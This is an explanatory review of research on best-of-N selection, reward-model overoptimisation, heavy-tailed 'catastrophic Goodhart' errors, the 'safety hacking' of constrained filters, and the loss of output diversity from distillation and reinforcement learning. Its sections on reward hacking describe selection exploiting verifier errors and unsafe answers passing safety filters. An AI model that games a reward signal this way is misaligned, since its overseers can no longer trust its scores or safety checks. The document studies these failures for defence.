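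The rank argument assumes that every sample is a different answer with its own rank, so it fails when answers repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two random samples are identical. The formula is accurate for long free-form text, which rarely repeats word for word, but it can be far off when a model keeps giving the same few answers.

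### More preference data allows harder selection

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the decline depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence.

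The log M term comes from the number of different answers that M comparisons can involve, which is at most 2M. In the paper's model, true rewards are independent normal draws, so the comparisons contain no information about any other answers. Even perfect use of the comparisons can do no better than find the best of those 2M answers, whose expected advantage over an average answer is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations.

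To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so returns for that proxy diminish sharply, but the exact form is uncertain. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M.

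The theory also indicates how N should change with the number of comparisons, M. The permitted divergence should grow as log M, and the divergence for best-of-N is about log N − 1, so the useful N should grow as a power of M. The paper's upper bound implies that N grows in proportion to M, while the selection procedure it proves effective implies growth in proportion to √M. A hundred times as many comparisons would then justify between ten and a hundred times as many samples. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' use a single "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so neither captures errors that the gold model shares with its proxies.

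### Heavy-tailed errors

Some kinds of error can eliminate the entire benefit of selection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and study answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold is similar to raising N. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

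Suppose the error in the proxy score is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of responses scoring above a threshold falls back to the model's ordinary average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy score almost always comes from a huge error, so it carries almost no information about quality. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward above the threshold instead grows without bound.

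Heavy tails also defeat a common training safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some models achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence, by very rarely producing an extremely overrated answer. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the proxy reward can be trusted.

The reward model scores that Kwa and colleagues examined didn't look heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring one was only about 1.9 points above average, and Llama would almost never have produced it. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because it concerns the tails of the scores, not the tails of the errors. Kwa and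 colleagues also acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

Yano and colleagues point out that accuracy keeps improving with more samples if the heavy tail belongs to the correct answers.

### When a safety filter lets something through

Many systems use two verifiers. A safety model first rejects answers it judges harmful, and a reward model then ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens to the unsafe answers that the safety model misses. They call it safety hacking when the system returns one of these answers.

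Ranking the accepted answers by reward can make unsafe outputs more common as N grows, whereas picking among them at random would keep the rate constant. Suppose one answer in a thousand is unsafe but passes the filter, and the reward model scores it above every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws one, and the chance of that reaches 95% at about 3,000 samples. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the average errors of the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small, so a low average error for the filter doesn't guarantee safety at large N.

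A simulation illustrates the effect. In it, 39% of answers are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejects the rest. The safe answers have a higher true reward, but the noise in the reward score is five times as large for the unsafe ones. As N increases from 1 to 8,192, the share of returned answers that are unsafe rises from 2.3% to 99.96%. When both groups have the same noise, that share falls to zero by N = 32. Repeated sampling does harm here only because the unsafe answers' scores have a longer upper tail.

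The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark as the ground truth for whether an answer was unsafe. The share of returned answers that this classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256.

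The unsafe rate rose because of prompts where a safe answer was available but an unsafe one outscored it. These prompts accounted for 11.7 percentage points of the unsafe rate at N = 256. The other 1.6 points came from prompts where every accepted answer was unsafe, an outcome that became less likely with more samples. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the unsafe rate rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

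The trend reversed when Wachi and colleagues ranked the same answers with a Skywork reward model, keeping the filter decisions and safety labels unchanged. The unsafe rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as N rose to 256. Among the accepted answers, the unsafe ones had the longer upper tail of reward scores under Beaver, while the safe ones did under Skywork. Testing the filter alone would have missed this difference, so developers need to test the filter and reward model together, at the N they intend to use.

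## How many samples should be drawn, and can small trials predict large ones?

Drawing more samples helps only while the verifier can separate correct answers from wrong ones among those it scores highest. To choose N, a developer needs to know how well the verifier does this, and a small trial contains very few answers with such high scores.

### The ROC curve

A verifier that gives scores has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f at each acceptance threshold. As the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest, both rates rise from 0 to 1. Plotting t against f gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A verifier that guesses at random produces the diagonal, while a perfect one reaches t = 1 while f is still 0.

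The slope of the curve at a given threshold is how common that score is among correct answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. The curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right, meaning that a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness. If scores in both groups are normally distributed but more spread out among wrong answers, as in the reward-hacking pattern, the slope falls to zero near the origin and the curve isn't concave.

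Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the ROC curve and the model's solve rate p together fix the accuracy of best-of-N on a given problem. No other property of the verifier matters. The formula is

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(f)^(N − 1) df,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and ψ(f) = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f) is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold with false-positive rate f. Best-of-N fails when a wrong answer comes first. Any of the N samples could be that answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the other N − 1 must all score below it. The integral averages over the possible scores of the wrong answer.

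If the curve is concave, this accuracy never falls as N grows, so reward hacking on a problem with right-or-wrong answers requires a curve that isn't concave.

### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Rejection sampling, as Dorner and colleagues use the term, means drawing answers until one scores above a fixed threshold and returning that one. If an answer is correct with probability p, and correct and wrong answers pass the threshold with probabilities t and f, then each draw passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). The method therefore needs 1/s samples on average, and its accuracy is tp/s, the precision ceiling at that threshold.

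If the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. For example, with a perfect verifier and a problem with p = 0.5, rejection sampling needs two samples on average and is always right, while best-of-2 is right only 75% of the time. Best-of-2 draws a second answer even when the first is correct, and stops after two even when both are wrong.

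The advantage disappears at large budgets. If the curve starts at the origin with slope g, both methods approach the accuracy

gp / (gp + 1 − p).

This is the precision ceiling again, with g in place of t/f. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Dorner and colleagues tested this using Qwen3 and Llama models both to write answers and to judge them. On GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. But rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and its threshold controls the number of samples only indirectly, so a hard problem can use far more than planned.

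*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit, β, on how far selection may move the returned answers from the base model's distribution. The average ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability under the base model can be at most β. Returning only correct answers requires β to be at least 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of solving the problem. For a problem the model solves 10% of the time, β must be at least 10.

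They compare each method with the best policy that the limit allows. As β increases from a low value, the gap in accuracy grows, because the ideal policy improves faster than an imperfect verifier can follow. In a middle range the gap may shrink or grow, depending on the verifier. Once β exceeds both 1/p and 1/s, the gap stays at

(1 − p)(1 − pJ/s),

where J = t − f is Youden's index, a standard measure of a classifier's quality. With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the gap is 21 points, exactly the distance from the 79% precision ceiling to 100%. Youden's index alone doesn't determine the ceiling. A verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0 also has J = 0.8, but its ceiling is 100%.

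Mukherjee and colleagues recommend best-of-N when the limit is loose. When the limit is tight, best-of-N can break it, and they recommend a version of rejection sampling that sometimes accepts answers the verifier would reject. This method requires an estimate of s, the share of answers that the verifier accepts.

### Two verifiers that look alike in a small trial

Accuracy at small N depends mostly on the upper right of the ROC curve, where the threshold is lenient, while accuracy at large N depends on the curve near the origin. The curve's shape in one region only weakly constrains its shape in the other.

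Two hypothetical verifiers score answers to a problem with p = 0.5. Both give a high score to 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest. Each also gives a top score to one answer in a thousand, taken from the high-scoring group. The first verifier gives the top score only to correct answers, and the second gives it only to wrong ones. The true-positive rates of the two ROC curves differ by less than 1.5 percentage points at any false-positive rate.

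| Samples | Top scores all correct | Top scores all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 62% |
| 10 | 85% | 84% |
| 100 | 87% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% |

A trial with ten samples would hardly distinguish the two verifiers. More generally, Dorner and colleagues prove that if a verifier's limiting accuracy is below 100%, then for any trial size there are other verifiers that match its accuracy as closely as desired throughout the trial, some ending at 0% and others at 100%.

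If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot decline, but it may either level off or climb to 100%. Without the rare top score, the curve for the verifier in the example would be concave and level off at 86%.

Real verifiers can diverge in this way too. On one GSM8K problem, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three samples, but their results differed beyond that. Across the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers at small budgets but differed at larger ones.

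### Forecasts from labelled trials

Small trials can still predict larger ones if they provide more than an accuracy curve. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per problem, in which every sample has both a correctness label and a verdict or score from the verifier. It estimates how solve rates vary across problems and how often the verifier errs, then averages the success formula over these estimates to predict accuracy at larger N.

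Iyengar compared SPLIT with a power law fitted to the pilot's accuracy curve. The table gives the average error over all sample counts between the pilot's N and the largest N tested. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues.

| What the method forecasts | Largest N | SPLIT error (points) | Power-law error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated accept/reject verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
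| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, model judge with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, highest judge score wins | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage only | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The power law is inaccurate in the first row because it keeps predicting growth after accuracy has levelled off. That row also favours SPLIT, because the simulated verifier makes the kind of errors that SPLIT's formula assumes. With real test suites, SPLIT's advantage is only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

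These forecasts don't contradict the impossibility result, because they rest on extra data and assumptions:

- **A fixed threshold.** An accept/reject verifier uses one point on the ROC curve, and that point stays the same as N grows. A pilot can measure it directly.
- **Pooling across problems.** One problem with 32 samples would rarely reveal a score that occurs once in a thousand answers. A hundred such problems provide 3,200 samples, which would contain about three, but they help only if the verifier behaves similarly on all of them.
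- **An assumed range of difficulty.** SPLIT usually assumes that solve rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This lets it estimate how many problems are very hard without solving them.
- **A representative pilot.** When Iyengar forecast the combined coverage of 175 SWE-bench systems from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method predicted far too little, because the later systems were much stronger.

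The first assumption fails when the highest-scoring answer is selected, and in that setting SPLIT predicts less accurately than the power law. SPLIT's forecast there depends on the estimated upper tail of the score distribution. Replacing the observed tail with that of a normal distribution changed the forecast from 5 points too high to 7 points too low. Developers using best-of-N with a reward model should therefore test at the N they plan to use, or at least collect enough labelled answers with top scores to check how many are correct.

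### Dividing a budget

Choosing between set-ups is easier than predicting their accuracy, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. On MATH with a simulated verifier, SPLIT's largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points across budgets, but the set-ups it chose were on average only 0.54 points worse than the best in hindsight.

Iyengar tested these choices on problems outside the pilot. Some version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets were too small for even one sample from it. SPLIT instead drew three samples from a smaller model.

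Adding a second model helps less than its accuracy suggests if both models fail on the same problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH, a forecast that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 points. SPLIT predicted 2.4, and the actual gain was 1.6.

The best threshold also depends on N. With one attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. To choose these settings, SPLIT relied on allowing the judge's error rates to vary between issues. A version that assumed the same rates for every issue lost 2.4 points, almost as much as using a fixed threshold of 0.5 did.

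### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far, a wrong answer and no answer have both counted as failures. But a faulty program that reaches users can do far more harm than a message that no solution was found.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −c. The system tries one answer at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts. An extra attempt is worthwhile only if more than c/(1 + c) of the answers accepted on that attempt are correct. That threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 80% when c = 4.

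The two-group model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval gives a worked example. As before, 58% of problems are easy (solve rate 0.87) and the rest are hard (0.13), and the tests' only error is to accept a quarter of the wrong programs. On the first attempt, the system returns a correct program with probability

0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13 = 0.559

and a wrong one with probability

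0.25 × (0.58 × 0.13 + 0.42 × 0.87) = 0.110.

If c = 1, the first attempt is worth 0.559 − 0.110 = 0.449. The system makes a second attempt only if the tests reject the first program, which happens 33% of the time.

After one rejection, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The table gives the probabilities for each attempt, counted over all problems.

| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 2 |
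|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | +0.449 | +0.339 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | +0.023 | −0.038 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | −0.011 | −0.050 |

The best number of attempts is two if c = 1 and one if c = 2. Above c = 5.1, even the first attempt loses value on average, so the system should return nothing. These limits apply even before counting the computation each attempt uses.

Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in real samples. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval problem from Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models and tried several values of the cost c. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, and when c was high enough, it was zero. When c was low, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, whose share of wrong accepted programs grew more slowly with further attempts. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

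### Stopping without labels

A deployed system doesn't know which of its answers are correct, so it can't measure the two score distributions directly. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that estimates them from the scores alone:

1. Draw and score at least 32 answers.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers.
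3. Check which distribution is wider. If it is the supposedly correct one, keep sampling.
4. If the supposedly wrong one is wider, estimate n*, the point at which the best wrong answer is expected to catch up with the best correct one.
5. Stop once the number of answers drawn reaches n*, and return the one with the highest score. Otherwise, continue up to the planned budget.

The table shows the results for a planned budget of 8,192 samples, both for all cases and for the hacking cases described earlier.

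| Reward model | Samples saved | All cases, full budget | All cases, early stopping | Hacking cases, full budget | Hacking cases, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 27.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 32.0% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

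The rule saves a fifth to a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it prevents only part of the damage from hacking. In the hacking cases, stopping at 32 samples would have given 16% to 25%.

The rule can fail when it mislabels the two groups. If wrong answers have the higher mean and correct answers the wider spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers at large N. The rule wrongly classifies this as reward hacking and may stop before the recovery. Yano and colleagues found these conditions in 1.4% of cases. Stopping only when the fitted means differ by at least 1 would reduce that to 0.4%, but also reduce the share of cases where stopping could help from 71% to 57%. If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, the rule never stops, and accuracy keeps falling.

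These percentages come from the true labels, so they don't include errors in the fit. On a problem with a solve rate of 1%, a set of 32 samples contains no correct answer 72% of the time, and both fitted groups then contain only wrong answers.

With accept/reject verification, the system can follow a simpler rule and stop at the first accepted answer, because further samples can't raise the expected accuracy on that problem. Iyengar simulated this rule on CodeContests using measured solve rates and verifier error rates. Stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget, with about the same success rate as the fixed plan.

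Using the saved samples on unsolved problems raised the success rate by an average of 0.37 points. Also choosing the model separately for each attempt brought the gain to 0.56 points, though the extra improvement could be chance. The gains were small partly because none of the models ever solved most of the problems. Accepted answers are also least reliable on the problems that receive the extra samples, so where wrong answers do serious harm, it may be better to leave the saved samples unused.

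## Do distilled and post-trained models produce more redundant samples?

A second copy of an answer adds nothing to a pool of candidates. Post-training, the stages that turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions or reasons step by step, usually makes samples more alike, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one family of models, the variants that learned from other models' answers kept 34% to 38% of the original variety, while the variants post-trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93%.

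### What can repeat, and how to measure it

| What repeats | Example | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Two identical programs | Chance that two samples are identical |
| Wording | Two proofs that share most of their phrases | Share of distinct word sequences |
| Approach | Two solutions that complete the square, in different words | Number of groups found by a judge or a program |
| Final answer | Two solutions that both end in 12 | Number of different answers |

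Measures of wording are a poor guide to whether two solutions take the same approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to MATH problems took the same approach. Approaches counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. After the researchers lightly reworded some solutions, those with the same approach scored as less similar than those with different approaches on standard measures of wording and meaning. A language-model judge did better, matching the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. The people agreed with each other on 80%.

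On some tasks a program can identify the solution, which removes the need for a judge. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of such tasks, ModeBench, which includes colouring graphs and writing short programs. If a share q_c of a model's correct answers uses solution c, the chance that two correct answers differ is

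1 − Σ q_c².

This is 0 if every correct answer is the same, 0.18 if two solutions split 90 to 10, and 0.5 if they split evenly.

Pass@N doesn't measure this kind of repetition. On any one problem, it depends only on the solve rate, as Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. A model that solves a problem half the time has the same pass@N whether it uses one solution or five. When Lee and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, but the number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

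Pass@N averaged over a benchmark gives some evidence of redundancy. If average pass@1 rises while average pass@N falls, the solve rate must have risen on some problems and fallen on others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 1%. Average pass@1 rises from 30% to about 46%, but average pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to 57%, because almost every sample for the second problem is now wrong.

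Token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next word or word fragment, is a poor measure of how much the reasoning differs between samples, because the wording of a step can vary while the step itself stays the same. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that two training methods designed to increase diversity raised entropy substantially without a matching gain in reasoning performance.

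### Why training concentrates probability

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. If another model wrote them, this is called distillation, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's patterns. When the answers come from only one or two similar teachers, the student is trained on a narrow range of answers.

Distillation can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, and the effect on diversity depends on whether it minimises forward or reverse KL divergence. Suppose the teacher splits its probability equally between two answers and the student gives only the first. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's answers, is infinite because the student never gives the second one. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's answers, is only log 2, or 0.69. When a student can't match the teacher exactly,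 reverse KL therefore penalises it less than forward KL does for dropping some answers. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes a comparison on translation, summarisation and arithmetic in which reverse KL gave the best performance and the least diversity, and forward KL the opposite.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, has a reverse-KL objective, so it also tends to concentrate probability on the favoured kind of answer. It can reduce variety most when the model still gives varied answers before tuning.

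Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has the model attempt each problem several times, then makes the successful attempts more likely. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain why this narrows the range of solutions the model produces even though every correct answer earns the same reward. The model learns only from the answers it samples. Suppose it uses one correct approach in 60% of attempts and another in 1%. In a batch of eight attempts, the common approach appears about five times, while the rare one appears in only 8% of batches. Each update widens the gap, and eventually the rare approach almost never appears. If two approaches start out equally likely, chance determines which one becomes dominant.

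In self-distillation, a model learns from a teacher that is a copy of itself given extra information, such as a correct solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies the case where the model sampled that solution itself. Solutions the model samples often are the most likely to become demonstrations, and the teacher then favours answers that resemble them.

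They also derive what each method would reach if training ran to its optimum. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, reinforcement learning would preserve the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers. Self-distillation would multiply that ratio by

exp(Δ / (1 + β)),

where β is the strength of the penalty and Δ is how much more the demonstrations raise the log-probability of the first answer than of the second. If the first answer starts three times as likely, Δ = 1 and β = 0, it ends about eight times as likely. The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, whereas the teacher in their experiments changes along with the student.

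### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3, in its 7-billion-parameter size, through three lines of training:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix of answers without reasoning traces, then went through the same two later stages.
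- **RL-Zero** applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, in six versions.

The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They measured variety in wording and meaning, whether answers contradicted each other, and the effective number of different answers. The table shows variety in meaning, calculated by converting each answer to a vector and averaging the distances between pairs. Changes are in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity.

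| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of diversity to its two teachers. Fine-tuning on Instruct's broader data brought diversity back up from 38% to 62%, which supports this explanation. However, the two data sets also differ in content and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Preference tuning then removed much of the diversity Instruct had regained, so the broader data gave no lasting advantage.

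RL-Zero kept 93% of the diversity, but its accuracy stayed close to the pretrained model's. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero versions solved 50% to 61% of problems with a single sample, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero may have stayed diverse partly because training changed it so little. The reward also mattered. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the diversity, and versions rewarded for working code kept 88%.

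Some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, they estimated that 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but under 10% on HumanEval.

Measuring only wording would have missed the loss of variety in Think's stories, because their score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Stopping the model from reasoning before it answered didn't restore the variety, so the reasoning format didn't cause the loss. The study removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so its results cover only the variety of final answers.

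The Instruct line also gains more from repeated sampling than the Think line on HumanEval. Think leads 87.7% to 81.2% with one sample but trails 95.7% to 98.2% with 16.

### Longer reinforcement learning

RL-Zero's small loss isn't typical of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The table shows average results on two harder mathematics benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

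| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Nearly all the gain in pass@1 came in the first five epochs, but half the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and a problem it solved at least once probably has a solve rate high enough to make pass@256 almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's most common solutions more likely.

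The decline is a net result. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above its starting level on the difficult benchmarks.

In ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three forms of reinforcement learning on five kinds of task, and the variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before this training, but as few as 22 after training with one variant of GRPO.

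They also tested seven leading commercial and open models from 2026. All of them averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, on tasks with up to 355. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid colouring in all 1,024 attempts at 128 graph problems, but two colourings of the same graph were identical 95% of the time. On the Python tasks, 512 attempts per problem produced between one and four of several hundred possible solutions. Because these were finished models, the test can't show which stage of training narrowed their range of solutions.

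### Self-distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained two models on multiple-choice science questions with GRPO and, separately, with two versions of self-distillation. One version used a single demonstration for each answer and the other used three.

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% |
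| Qwen3-8B, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one demonstration | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, three demonstrations | 68.7% | 75.3% |

The Qwen figures compare two copies of the model, one trained with GRPO and the other with self-distillation. The GRPO copy scored 71.9% at pass@1 and 83.6% at pass@16, while the self-distilled copy scored 73.4% and 78.5%. Robert and Qader's review presents these differences as changes caused by self-distillation, but the results don't include the model before training. They therefore show that self-distillation left less variety than GRPO did, but not how much it removed. The self-distilled Qwen models also had higher token entropy than the GRPO model, despite their lower pass@16.

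Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the gap, since varied guessing raises pass@16. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. In a second experiment without this problem, a smaller Qwen3 model had to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, some easier than others. The self-distilled version explored the fewest kinds of route and failed on test graphs where some routes were blocked. Giving the teacher correct and varied demonstrations from other models didn't help.

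*Beyond Imitation* (2026) likewise found that self-distillation generally made the answers of Qwen3-4B more similar in wording than GRPO did.

### Results that point the other way

Rath and colleagues found a different order when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics. They tried GRPO, self-distillation and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on the shortest of its own solutions that pass the verifier. The first column of numbers shows the change in the number of different final answers among 32 samples.

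| Training | Change in different answers | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.30 | 63.4% | 96.9% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | +0.56 | 57.1% | 97.2% |
| Self-distillation | −0.34 | 59.9% | 97.0% |

Self-distillation narrowed the answers less than GRPO did, but this was a single run. Its pass@1 rose by only 0.6 points, so the model may have learned very little. Answers became more varied after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, partly because more of them were wrong, with pass@1 falling below its starting level. The correct solutions were still more varied than GRPO's, with 51% of three-word sequences distinct, compared with 44% for GRPO.

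Rath and colleagues also cite Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) for the claim that GRPO can raise token entropy. The main evidence in that paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, is a count of words such as "wait" and "maybe". These words became more common when GRPO trained a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and rarer under self-distillation. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, both methods made them rarer. Such words show a model reconsidering within one answer, which doesn't mean that its separate answers differ. The four-point rise in Think's last stage, though small, is better evidence that reinforcement learning can add variety.

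Distillation can even increase coverage. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B to match the probabilities of a teacher that had already learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, the results were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| Student after standard distillation | 46.4% | 65.0% |
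| Student after modified distillation | 47.8% | 70.0% |
| Teacher | 47.6% | 67.5% |

Standard distillation raised pass@16 by 25 points but left the student slightly behind its teacher. Yang and colleagues had found that most of the entropy loss came from a very large number of small corrections at words where the student and teacher already nearly agreed. Their modified method closed the gap with the teacher. When a correction would reduce entropy, the method multiplies it by |q − p| / (q + p), where p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the word. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, 6% of the correction remains.

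Whether a model was distilled is therefore a poor guide to how redundant its samples will be. Models lose variety most clearly through fine-tuning on a narrow set of teachers, preference tuning when the model is still varied, and reinforcement learning that continues after pass@1 has levelled off. Self-distillation from sampled solutions usually leaves less variety than GRPO, with pass@16 lower by 5 to 9 points on the science questions.

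### Training methods that preserve variety

The simplest remedy is to stop reinforcement learning early. Chen and colleagues also propose giving the most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skipping those it usually solves. Combined with a smaller reward for success, this method reached 37.1% at pass@1 and 79.8% at pass@256 on the two benchmarks above, almost matching the accuracy of ordinary training with no loss of coverage.

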